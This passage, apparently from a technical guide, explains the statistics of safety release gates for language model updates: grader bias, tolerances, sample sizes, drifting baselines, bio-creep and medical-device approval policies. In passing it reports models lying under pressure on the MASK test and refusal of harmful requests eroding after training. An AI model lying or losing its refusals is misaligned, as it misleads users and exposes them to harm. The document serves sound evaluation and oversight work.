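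In a comparison between two versions, much of this calibration error cancels if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where the rates differed. Two LLM graders were used to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on a difficult knowledge test. On biology questions, both graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. Applying one calibration to both models produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better.

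Those graders were exceptionally poor on Gemma's biology answers, and a good grader should cause smaller errors in a release gate, but even a small difference in its accuracy between versions can matter. If the grader's specificity were 0.97 on the incumbent's responses and 0.94 on the candidate's, two equally safe versions would appear 2.8 points apart, and running more prompts would only make the false difference look more certain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that graders validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's. The developer should therefore have people label responses from both versions, and correct each score separately if the grader's error rates differ.

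### Hardware, providers and official guidance

The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it and how. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives several reasons. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. Providers may also compress a model to save memory, limit how much text it can read or misconfigure the template that formats its input. The paper does not estimate how large these effects are.

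A developer can roughly estimate how much scores vary from day to day by running the incumbent on several days through the same service that will test the candidate. If the incumbent's scores vary more between days than between runs on the same day, the gate needs a larger allowance than the variance formula gives. Re-evaluating the incumbent alongside the candidate, as NVIDIA's gate does, removes much of the day-to-day variation from the comparison.

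The network's document, published in July 2026, tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per item and check LLM graders against human judgements. It builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, opened for comment in January with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. This advice is useful for designing a release gate, but the network's document excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it gives no advice on how large a drop should block a release.

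### What a tolerance buys

The earlier comparison of release rules used a tolerance of 5 points. The table below adds smaller tolerances, using the worked example's standard error of 1.87 points, one answer per prompt and a normal approximation.

| Tolerance | Blocks an unchanged model | Passes a true 3-point decline | Passes a true 5-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 30% | 14% | 2% |
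| 2 points | 14% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 points | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 5 points | 0.4% | 86% | 50% |

No tolerance in the table does well in every column. A 1-point tolerance catches most real declines but blocks almost a third of unchanged models, while a 3-point tolerance rarely blocks an unchanged model but misses half of all 3-point declines. Sampling five answers per prompt would improve this trade-off by lowering the standard error to 1.22 points. A 2-point tolerance would then block an unchanged model 5% of the time and pass a true 3-point decline only 21% of the time.

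The percentages are less exact than they look, because scores on 200 prompts move in half-point steps. The candidate's score fell by exactly 3 points, so it passes if the rule blocks drops of more than 3 points and fails if the rule blocks drops of 3 points or more. With 14 changed prompts, an unchanged model would fail the first version of the rule 2.9% of the time and the second 9.0%. The developer should decide such details before seeing the results.

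Developers cannot set the margin from noise alone. The table gives the error rates for each tolerance, but they still have to decide how bad a 3-point decline would be and how many false blocks they would accept to prevent one.

If developers set the margin equal to the noise, those with fewer prompts would accept a larger real decline, even though a decline of the same size would harm users just as much. With the same proportion of changed prompts, the 95% allowance for chance is 9.7 points on a benchmark of 20 prompts and 1.0 point on one of 2,000, so the developer with 20 prompts would accept nearly ten times as much real decline.

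The measured noise may, however, show that a benchmark is too small for the developer's chosen margin. If the developer can accept a decline of at most 1 point, a 3-point tolerance on these 200 prompts would pass a candidate at that limit 86% of the time. A 1-point tolerance would pass that candidate half the time and block 30% of unchanged models. Neither tolerance reliably separates a harmless update from one at the limit, so the developer needs a more precise test.

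## How many prompts are needed to detect a decline that matters

A developer can calculate how many prompts a gate needs before writing any of them. The number depends on the margin, the error rate, the power and the share of prompts on which the two versions will probably get different verdicts. For margins of 1 or 2 points, it is usually in the thousands, while many safety benchmarks have a few hundred prompts or fewer. Some gates therefore use margins that are too small for their benchmarks to test reliably.

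### Sample size for a non-inferiority gate

Suppose the candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent. The measured change then varies around zero, so the candidate passes with the desired power only if the margin $m$ is wide enough to cover two allowances for chance, one for each kind of error:

$$m = (z_\alpha + z_\beta) \times SE.$$

For a 5% error rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. When the versions are equally safe, the squared standard error is the discordant share $d$ divided by the number of prompts $n$. Substituting and solving for $n$ gives

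$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \, d}{m^2}, \qquad \frac{6.18 \times 0.07}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}082.$$

So with 7% discordant prompts, as in the worked example, a 2-point margin takes about 1,082 prompts.

| Comparison | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, 3% discordant | 75 | 464 | 1,855 |
| Paired, 7% discordant | 174 | 1,082 | 4,328 |
| Unpaired, both versions at 94% | 279 | 1,744 | 6,974 |

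The unpaired figures are prompts per version. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The 200 prompts in the worked example are enough for a 5-point margin but less than a fifth of the number needed for a 2-point margin.

Pairing reduces the number of prompts by 38% here, and often by more. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with standard power calculators. With three of the five tools and formulas he tried, multiplying the unpaired result for one version by one minus the correlation gives half the correct number. In the worked example, that mistake would lead to about 540 prompts for a 2-point margin. The gate would still limit false releases to 5%, because it uses the measured standard error, but it would hold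 back 45% of equally safe candidates.

The calculation assumes no true change in safety. The result is sensitive to this assumption because the number of prompts needed depends on the distance between the true change and the margin. With a 2-point margin, a candidate that is truly 1 point better needs about 480 prompts for an 80% chance of release, while one that is 1 point worse, and so still acceptable, needs about 4,300.

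The developer also has to estimate the discordant share in advance, preferably from earlier pairs of versions on the same benchmark. Most published figures for real updates concern ability, not safety. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of open-weight models. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 of the tasks analysed, and the updates broke between 17 and 40 of those. The lowest break rate these figures allow is 5.7% (17 of 296), slightly above the 5.3% in the worked example, and fixes would add to the discordant share. If a developer plans for a share of 7% and it turns out to be 15%, the gate will be much harder to pass.

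Rare harms need more prompts even though they produce fewer discordant ones. If the unsafe-response rate is 1%, a 1-point margin would let it double. With that margin and 1% of prompts discordant, the formula gives about 620 prompts. If the unsafe-response rate, the margin and the discordant share are all ten times smaller, it gives about 6,200. The AdvBench set in Kaur's calculations has 520 prompts, which is too few for either case.

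### The smallest decline a benchmark can address

Most developers start with a benchmark of fixed size. They can turn the formula around and ask what margin it supports:

$$m = 2.49 \times \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

| Prompts | Smallest workable margin | Unsafe responses per 100 at the margin, up from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.3 points | 15.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 points | 12.6 |
| 200 | 4.7 points | 10.7 |
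| 520 | 2.9 points | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 8.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 6.9 |

"Workable" means that an equally safe candidate passes 80% of the time at 7% discordance. The same figures are roughly the declines that a detected-drop gate would catch 80% of the time if it allowed no real decline. A detected-drop gate with a 5-point margin is much less sensitive, and on 200 prompts it reliably catches only declines of about 10 points or more.

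The share of discordant prompts matters as much as the number of prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods on 200 questions about videos, where one method did better on 18 questions and the other on 17. With 17.5% of the questions discordant, the smallest difference that a two-sided test would detect 80% of the time was 8.3 points. In other comparisons in the same study, only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions were discordant, so a measured gain of 3.0 points in one of them was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between methods that disagreed more often. The paper also notes that smaller differences can still be detected, but are missed more often than they are found.

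The normal approximation is too crude for very small benchmarks, but the developer can count discordant prompts directly instead. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of reliability controls for AI agents, used 60 tasks per benchmark. A two-sided exact test at the 5% level needs at least six discordant tasks to reach significance, and if there are exactly six, all must be in the same direction. A measured difference under 10 points therefore could not be significant. If a control had truly improved 5% of tasks and harmed none, the test would have detected the improvement about 8% of the time. Detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

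A release gate only needs to detect declines, so it can use the one-sided exact test that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes. Five breaks and no fixes are then enough to flag a decline, and the chance of detecting a 5-point decline on 60 prompts rises from 8% to only 18%.

A new benchmark sized from an old result that was just significant will have about half the prompts it needs for 80% power. A difference exactly at the two-sided 5% threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, while 80% power requires 2.80, and the square of the ratio between them is about one half. For example, Kotawala calculates that reliably detecting a gap the size of the one mentioned earlier, 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, would take about twice as many questions. Even large benchmarks can be too small when the models are close. On MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between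 neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

### A refusal test with 10 prompts, then 50

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on its own answers to maths problems and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. On 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points, which is one prompt's worth of refusals, and the rate had moved up and down between training rounds instead of falling steadily. Even so, the result agreed with earlier reports that such training erodes safety, and it would have been easy to publish.

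They then wrote 50 prompts in nine categories, from fraud to self-harm, and sampled four answers to each. They ran this larger test three times on the same stored models.

| How the model chose which of its answers to train on | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept those that matched the known solution | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Kept those that agreed with a majority of its answers | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

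The table shows changes in the refusal rate in percentage points. The model already had the 10-point fall in the top row. In the bottom row, one run showed a statistically significant fall of 11.5 points, which neither of the other two runs reproduced. A developer who had done only that run would have seen a significant safety regression.

Xu and colleagues conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points. This is a little too strong, because 11 points is roughly the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, not an upper limit on the change. The 95% interval from the significant run extends to a fall of 19.6 points. They are right not to conclude either that the training eroded safety or that it did not.

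With a 5-point margin and 95% one-sided bounds, the release decision would have depended only on the choice of rule in all four runs that have a reported interval. The detected-drop rule would have released the model every time, though only narrowly in the run with the 11.5-point fall. The non-inferiority rule would have held it back every time, including in two runs where the measured fall was half a point.

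### A gate that no candidate could pass

The handwritten-digits experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a more extreme case. They trained a small neural network to recognise digits, continued training it on only the digits 0 to 4, and blended the old and new weights to produce candidates. Each digit was a slice, and the gate required evidence that accuracy on every slice had fallen by no more than 3 points. The continued network's accuracy was 73.0%, against 94.8% for the incumbent, but the blended candidates were about as accurate as the incumbent overall. In a follow-up that continued training on all ten digits, the blended candidates were slightly more accurate than the incumbent. No candidate passed the gate in any of the five repetitions of either experiment.

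It could hardly have done anything else with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. The gate used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1 and doesn't rely on a normal approximation. With 36 images, the resulting bound subtracts about 41 points from the measured change. A candidate would therefore have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, but the incumbent was already right about 95% of the time, which left room for a gain of only about 5 points.

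The experiment would have been too small even with a more precise test. If a candidate had broken none of 36 answers, an exact calculation would still allow a break rate of up to 8%. Bringing that limit below 3% takes 99 images per digit with no breaks. The choice of test matters a good deal at larger sample sizes, though. For the worked example with a 2-point margin, Zhang and colleagues' sample-size formula for the Hoeffding test gives about 45,000 prompts, compared with 1,082 under the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for most prompts getting the same verdict from both versions. Zhang and colleagues present the formula as sufficient but not necessary, and they recommend more precise tests where valid ones exist.

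They describe the result as a check that the fallback works and an illustration of low power, which is fair. A developer who set up such a gate without doing the calculation might instead conclude that its candidates were unsafe.

### More prompts or more answers

Two of these sources seem to give opposite advice. Wang, whose data usually showed more answer noise than prompt noise, recommends averaging several answers per prompt. He calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a paired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of 8 points to be significant, or 2 to 4 points if the evaluator averages over many answers. Xu and colleagues, who sampled four answers to each of their 50 prompts, write that "prompts, not samples, are the unit that has to grow".

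The sample-size formula shows how both can be right. With $K$ answers per prompt from each version, Miller replaces the discordant share by the sum of the two variances from the previous section:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \left(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K\right)}{m^2}.$$

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the $\sigma_w^2$ term, so the between-prompt variance $\sigma_b^2$ sets a minimum number of prompts. The table uses a 2-point margin and splits a total variance of 0.07 in two ways.

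| Answers per prompt | Prompts if 0.02 is between prompts | Prompts if 0.05 is between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,082 | 1,082 |
| 2 | 696 | 928 |
| 5 | 464 | 835 |
| 10 | 387 | 804 |
| Unlimited | 310 | 773 |

In the middle column, five answers per prompt cut the number of prompts needed by more than half, so Wang's advice is very useful there. In the right-hand column, they cut it by less than a quarter. In both cases, 200 prompts are too few to support a 2-point margin, however many times the models answer each one. In a similar example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

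If a new prompt costs no more than another answer to an old one, the developer should choose the new prompt. With 200 answers from 200 prompts, the standard error is 1.9 points under either split. With 200 answers from 50 prompts, the design of the refusal test, it would be 2.5 points under the first split and 3.3 under the second. Wang's advice applies when the set of prompts is fixed or new prompts are expensive, which is usually the case for someone using a published benchmark.

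When a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as one more graded answer from each version, the cheapest design uses about

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

answers per prompt. If writing and checking a prompt costs 20 times as much as another pair of answers, this gives seven answers under the first split and three under the second.

The refusal test supports the advice to add prompts less strongly than it seems to. Its three runs used the same 50 prompts and the same stored models, so the swing from −1.5 to −11.5 and back came from variation in the answers, and averaging more answers to those prompts would have reduced it. The stronger evidence for adding prompts is that answers to the same prompt tended to agree, which made the variance of the refusal rate 1.8 to 2.8 times as large as it would have been with 200 independent answers.

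There is some evidence that single answers are noisy on safety prompts too. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered each harmful prompt 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures. A single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Two runs of this unchanged model would therefore disagree on between 7.5% and 15% of prompts, at least as many as the 7% in the worked example. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt, which brings agreement to 95%. That is good advice for getting the right verdict on each prompt, but if a gate uses only the average, the money might be better spent on new prompts.

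### Labelling only the disagreements

In some evaluations, inputs are plentiful and the cost lies in having people label them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* describes a protocol for that case, called DISCERN. It starts from the point behind McNemar's test, that an input on which both versions give the same output contributes nothing to the difference between them. If $\rho$ is the share of inputs on which the outputs differ and $\Delta$ is the true change in the error rate, then

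$$|\Delta| \le \rho.$$

A developer can measure $\rho$ by running both versions on unlabelled traffic. If the upper confidence bound on $\rho$ is below the margin, the update cannot be worse than the margin allows, and DISCERN approves it without any labels. This often works when the developer has compressed a model to save memory or retrained it with a new random seed.

If the versions disagree more often, DISCERN uses human labels for a random sample of the disagreements. It weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. An automated judge can choose which disagreements to sample more heavily. A bad judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, as long as nobody sees the correct answer before deciding whether to request a label.

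With DISCERN, the developer can check the result after every input and stop as soon as it is clear. Doing this with an ordinary confidence interval would be another way of rerunning a gate until it passes. DISCERN uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones. When Kotawala applied a similar method to leaderboards, the threshold for a significant difference roughly doubled.

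The paper tests the protocol on hundreds of pairs of classifiers with known error rates. With a 1-point margin, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same statistical method was used but every input was labelled. DISCERN raised an alarm on 651 of 660 test runs with a planted decline of at least 2 points, and it never raised one on an update that was no worse.

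These are large reductions in labels, but not in inputs. DISCERN caught the planted declines after a median of 964 inputs, but it needed far more to approve an acceptable update using labels. In those audits the number of labels was about 20,000 times the disagreement rate, which implies that an approval typically needed at least 20,000 inputs. A company with live traffic has that many, but a team with 200 handwritten jailbreaks does not. With 7% disagreement, approval without labels would also be impossible at a 5-point margin.

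A more basic obstacle for most safety benchmarks is that DISCERN needs outputs a computer can compare directly, such as "spam" and "not spam". Two versions of a chatbot almost never give identical replies to a harmful request, so nearly every prompt counts as a disagreement, and a judge has to grade all the replies to find out which disagreements matter. The paper extends the method to some numerical scores but explicitly excludes free text that a judge has to grade.

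A developer might try to get round this by having an automated grader mark every reply and people check only the prompts where its verdicts on the two models differ. This uses reviewers' time sensibly, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the grader may wrongly pass an unsafe reply from the candidate and correctly pass the incumbent's. The prompt then looks like an agreement, and nobody checks it. DISCERN seems better suited to the classifiers that some developers place around a model to block harmful requests, since these output a simple label.

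### When a team cannot afford enough prompts

Suppose the team behind the worked example wants a 2-point margin but cannot write another 882 prompts. Its easiest option is to sample more answers per prompt, which supporters of all three rules should welcome. Under the more favourable split, five answers per prompt would reduce the smallest workable margin from 4.7 points to 3.0. The team could also merge small slices before the test, but it would then not know which of the merged slices had declined.

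The team could widen the margin to 5 points. Supporters of a non-inferiority rule would accept this only if the team can argue that the harm from 11 unsafe responses per hundred, up from 6, is tolerable. Having only 200 prompts does not justify the wider margin. Supporters of an absolute threshold would question why the margin should depend on the incumbent, but a small benchmark limits them too, since even a perfect score on 50 prompts supports a floor of only about 94% on the rate of safe responses.

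The team could instead keep the 2-point margin and accept low power. With 474 prompts, a non-inferiority gate would still limit false releases to 5%, but it would hold back half of all equally safe candidates. With 200 prompts, it would hold back about 72%. A team that releases twice a year might tolerate that, or might respond to a failed gate by paying for a larger test. If a team releases every week, the gate would effectively freeze releases, and people would soon find a way around it.

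Supporters of a detected-drop rule would keep the 200 prompts as a check for serious breakage and look for smaller declines with other methods, such as a skilled red-team campaign or a limited release with close monitoring. This is probably the most realistic choice for a small team, provided the team doesn't describe a pass as evidence that safety is unchanged. The team should publish the verdict together with the smallest decline that the gate could reliably detect. For example, it could write "No decline detected; this test would often miss one of less than 5 points", which is much more informative than "comparable to the previous model".

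## How a baseline goes stale and hides decline

The same candidate can pass or fail a gate depending on which baseline it has to match, however many prompts the gate uses. The baseline could be a score committed a year ago, the latest release's score, or a fresh run of the incumbent.

### An old, low baseline

Suppose a developer commits a baseline safe-response rate of 90% with a 3-point tolerance. Better training then raises the rate to 97%, but nobody updates the baseline. A candidate that scores 88% passes the gate because it is only 2 points below the baseline. But it is 9 points below the model people are using, and releasing it would raise unsafe responses from 3 to 12 per hundred prompts.

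On 200 prompts, a drop from 97% to 88% is about 3.5 standard errors even without pairing, so noise is not why the gate missed it. A detected-drop rule with a 3-point margin would have blocked the candidate if it had used the incumbent's score as the baseline.

A baseline that is too low tends to stay in place because it only makes the gate easier to pass, whereas one that is too high blocks good releases, so the team soon investigates.

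### Small declines that add up

Updating the baseline at every release keeps it from going stale, but it can hide a gradual decline. If each of five releases is 2 points worse than the one before, all five can pass a 3-point tolerance while the safe-response rate falls from 97% to 87%.

Programmers know this problem from speed tests. *Using benchmarking to guard against gradual performance regressions*, a discussion on the Swift programming language forum, describes the usual setup, in which an automated test compares new code with the current main version and allows a small slowdown. Each accepted slowdown becomes part of the next baseline, which can lead to "death by a thousand tiny regressions". One developer recalls a major project whose program ran 5% faster after the removal of a batch of work, all of which had passed as causing no regression.

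More data does not solve the problem. The table shows the chance that all five releases pass, assuming that 7% of prompts are discordant in each test and that the tests are independent.

| Rule, with a limit of 3 points | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tolerance | 17% | 79% | over 99% |
| Detected drop | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Non-inferiority | under 0.01% | 4% | 92% |

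A larger benchmark makes the slide more likely under every rule, because a more precise test correctly passes a true decline of 2 points, which is within the limit. The non-inferiority rule prevents the slide on 200 prompts only because it blocks so many models, including about half of those that haven't changed.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard treatment and then serves as the comparison for the next drug. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, trace the concern to a 2003 paper by D'Agostino and colleagues, and add that worried members of the US Congress prompted a government study of how the FDA used such trials.

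*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this decline with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Careless trials speed up the decline. If 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

The evidence that bio-creep has happened is weaker. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected the results of 63 registered trials and found, to their surprise, that the new treatments were slightly better on average. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent.

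Gladstone and Vach's later study was less reassuring. They simulated 174 trials 10,000 times each, using the trials' actual margins and sample sizes. Their middle scenario assumed that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard. Of the treatments that passed, 52% were still worse, and in the median trial a treatment declared non-inferior had a 56% chance of being worse. That figure depends heavily on the assumed 69%. If half of new treatments were worse before testing, 36% of those that passed would be worse.

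The two studies are compatible because creep depends on the candidates submitted as well as on the test. If most candidates are safer than their predecessors, the gains will usually outweigh a few small declines. A developer who trains mainly for capability and checks safety afterwards has less reason to expect that.

### Approval policies for medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; journal version 2021) studied the problem for AI models that diagnose patients. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers update such models under a plan agreed in advance, but had not specified what test an update should pass.

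The simulated models had two scores, sensitivity (the share of sick patients they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). An update was acceptable if it lowered neither score by more than 5 points and raised at least one. In one simulation, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other. The score that dropped alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

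| Policy | What an update is compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing: no updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | The first approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Reset is a rolling baseline, and in the steady decline it lost about 7 points on both scores. Baseline resisted that decline but did badly once the models had improved, because almost any update could beat the first version. It approved about 42 updates in the second simulation, versus about 3 under Reset, and finished 5 points lower. This is the same failure as the 88% candidate passing against a 90% baseline. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer could still defend Baseline by arguing that the law only requires a device to be better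 than no device.

BAC did well in both. It compares each update with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so it needs no correction for the number of comparisons. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, the "bad approval count" it is named after, within a moving time window. Each test uses up part of an error allowance, and the policy recovers that part when the test leaves the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would eventually run out and the policy could approve almost nothing.

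This protection slows good updates. When every proposed model was 4 points better than the approved one, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset. Losing 1.8 points seems reasonable to avoid a 7-point decline, but a developer whose models nearly always improve would get little benefit in return.

BAC also fails if the ranking of versions keeps changing. In a simulation where proposed models were worse on average but looked better at certain times, its average sensitivity was 2.5 points lower than that of never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, explains that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Safety testing may often break that condition, because attackers invent new jailbreaks and two versions can rank differently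 on old prompts than on current ones.

### Does DISCERN rule out bio-creep?

DISCERN, the protocol that labels only the inputs on which two versions disagree, has a guarantee that covers a whole series of releases. The developer starts with a total error budget, say 5%, and gives each successive audit a smaller share. If each share is inversely proportional to the square of the audit's number, the first audit gets about 3%, the tenth gets 0.03%, and the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth audit needs only about twice as many labels as the first.

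DISCERN then has at least a 95% probability of never issuing a false verdict, no matter how many releases there are. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement*, the budget "already rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense".

The guarantee about false verdicts is correct, but it does not rule out the gradual decline that most people mean by bio-creep. A "safe" verdict means only that any decline from the *current* incumbent is smaller than the margin. With a 1-point margin, ten releases could each be 0.9 points worse than the last, and the safe-response rate could fall from 97% to 88% without any false verdicts. After $N$ releases with margin $\varepsilon$, the guarantee limits the total decline only to $N\varepsilon$.

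In practice, DISCERN would probably catch declines that close to the margin, because it also raises an alarm when the data show any decline. If the true decline is 0.9 points, the data will usually rule out no decline before they rule out a decline of 1 point. Smaller declines are more likely to get through. At 0.4 points, the approval will tend to come before the alarm, and ten such releases would take the rate from 97% to 93%, more than doubling unsafe responses. The paper's own tests include approvals of real declines of 0.5 to 1 point, which the paper acknowledges is a consequence of allowing a margin.

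Feng and colleagues treat bio-creep and the growing chance of a false verdict as separate problems. DISCERN's budget solves only the second, while BAC also compares each candidate with older versions. A developer could add that comparison to DISCERN by also auditing the candidate against an old release. That audit would need more labels, because versions further apart usually disagree more often.

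### Lucky and unlucky baseline runs

A baseline can be wrong on the day it is committed. Under the noise split used earlier, where most of the variance comes from random variation between answers, repeated runs of one model on the same 200 prompts have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so about one run in 27 will be at least 2 points too high.

If the stored baseline score is 2 points too high, an unchanged model will fail a 3-point tolerance 19% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the baseline is accurate. If the baseline is 2 points too low, a model that is truly 3 points worse will pass 96% of the time instead of 50%.

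The baseline's error carries into every comparison until somebody replaces the file, while the error in the candidate's run changes each time. A team that tested ten unchanged candidates against the lucky baseline would get about two false blocks and might look for a fault in its training. The simplest protection is to run the incumbent several times before committing its score. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 points, and the developer has to do the extra runs only once.

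Some teams raise the baseline whenever a release beats it, so that the standard can only go up. This builds luck into the baseline, although it looks cautious. Even if nothing really changes from one release to the next, scores still vary by chance, and the team keeps the highest one so far as its baseline.

| Runs so far | Average excess of the highest score | Chance of blocking an unchanged model |
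|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 3% |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 10% |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 16% |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 23% |

The last column again uses a 3-point tolerance. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when a developer uses one noisy test to choose among many candidates, but in their case it let harmful models through instead of blocking sound ones, as it does here.

A rolling baseline has a milder version of this bias, because a candidate that has just passed is more likely to have had a lucky run than an unlucky one. The developer should therefore run it again and commit the new score.

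### Baselines that are no longer comparable

xAI tests whether its models refuse harmful requests with several thousand prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. While testing Grok 4.1, the company discovered that an error in the settings had limited the results in its earlier model cards to the English prompts. xAI disclosed this in the Grok 4.1 card and warned that the new figures were "not directly comparable" with the old ones.

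Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in Thinking mode and 5% without it. The card's refusal table has no corrected figure for Grok 4, so readers cannot tell whether refusals improved or declined. xAI deserves credit for reporting the mistake, but running Grok 4 on all six languages would have fixed the comparison.

An error like this can easily exceed a tolerance. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests in English and 8% in each of the other five languages, with equal numbers of prompts per language. The result is 2% for English alone and 7% for all six languages, so a gate with a 3-point tolerance would block a model that had not changed. If the developer had kept the wrong setting for both versions, the comparison would have been fair, but the gate could not have detected a decline in the other languages.

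The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, later changed how it grades MASK, the test of whether a model lies under pressure. The new version, "MASK-Rectified", does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on this version, compared with 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking on the original. The new rule seems sensible, since playing a role is not lying, but readers cannot tell from these two figures how much of the fall came from more honest models and how much from the change in grading.

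SpaceXAI handled this change better than the refusal error, because it also reported Grok 4.5's score on the new test, 0.67%. The dishonesty rate therefore nearly tripled in one release. The card does not give the number of questions, but if there were still about 1,000, the rise would be roughly 2.4 standard errors even without pairing.

A gate that kept the 3-point tolerance from the old scale would have passed Grok 4.6, since the rise was only 1.2 points. Three points was a small change when typical scores were near 50%, but on a baseline of 0.67% it would allow the rate to more than quintuple. A developer who changes the grading therefore has to set a new margin as well as a new baseline.

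Even a recent figure can be wrong. SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August 2026 and corrected its MASK results, among others, five days later. Anyone who had copied the original figure into a baseline file would still have the wrong one unless they noticed the correction.

### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy prevents all four failures.

| Remedy | Old, low baseline | Gradual decline | Lucky run | Changed test | Main cost |
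|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the incumbent beside the candidate | Prevents | Does not prevent | Stops the error persisting | Prevents | Twice the evaluation work |
| Fixed anchor plus rolling comparison | Prevents | Limits | Does not prevent | Prevents if both are rerun | Keeping an old version usable |
| Cumulative decline budget | Prevents | Limits | Does not prevent | Does not prevent | Very large tests |
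| Expiry date | Limits | Depends on the renewal | Limits | Limits | Regular reruns, possible delays |
| Raise only on confirmed gains | Prevents if the gain is large | Prevents while the anchor stays fixed | Mostly prevents | Does not prevent | Misses small gains |

The best first step is to rerun the incumbent under the same conditions as the candidate, as NVIDIA's gate does. A lucky run then affects only one decision. Several of the Swift developers recommended reruns because the machines that run automated tests vary too much for stored timings to be reliable. One found rerunning for every change annoying and now does it only before a release.

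The Swift developers also suggested storing baselines only for measures that barely vary, such as the number of memory allocations, and allowing no regression in those. This works well for ordinary programs, but a language model's safe-response rate is not that stable.

Rerunning the incumbent does not prevent gradual decline. To do that, the developer also needs to compare every candidate with an older version, called an anchor. Suppose the gate allows a 3-point drop from the incumbent and a 4-point drop from an anchor that scored 97%. Ignoring noise, the gate would pass the first two releases in the earlier example, at 95% and 93%, and block the third, at 91%.

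In its guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices, the FDA (2024) recommends that manufacturers test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version. The agency also requires a fixed baseline when a company seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the rules, explains that the company must use the version the agency cleared, before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the baseline only after going through its own new submission.

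Drug researchers have proposed similar remedies. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine treatments, recommends basing margins at least partly on the existing drug's original placebo-controlled trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids creep in studies of shorter treatments by testing all the durations in one trial, instead of shortening the standard treatment a little after each successful trial. A developer could likewise run its last five releases side by side once or twice a year.

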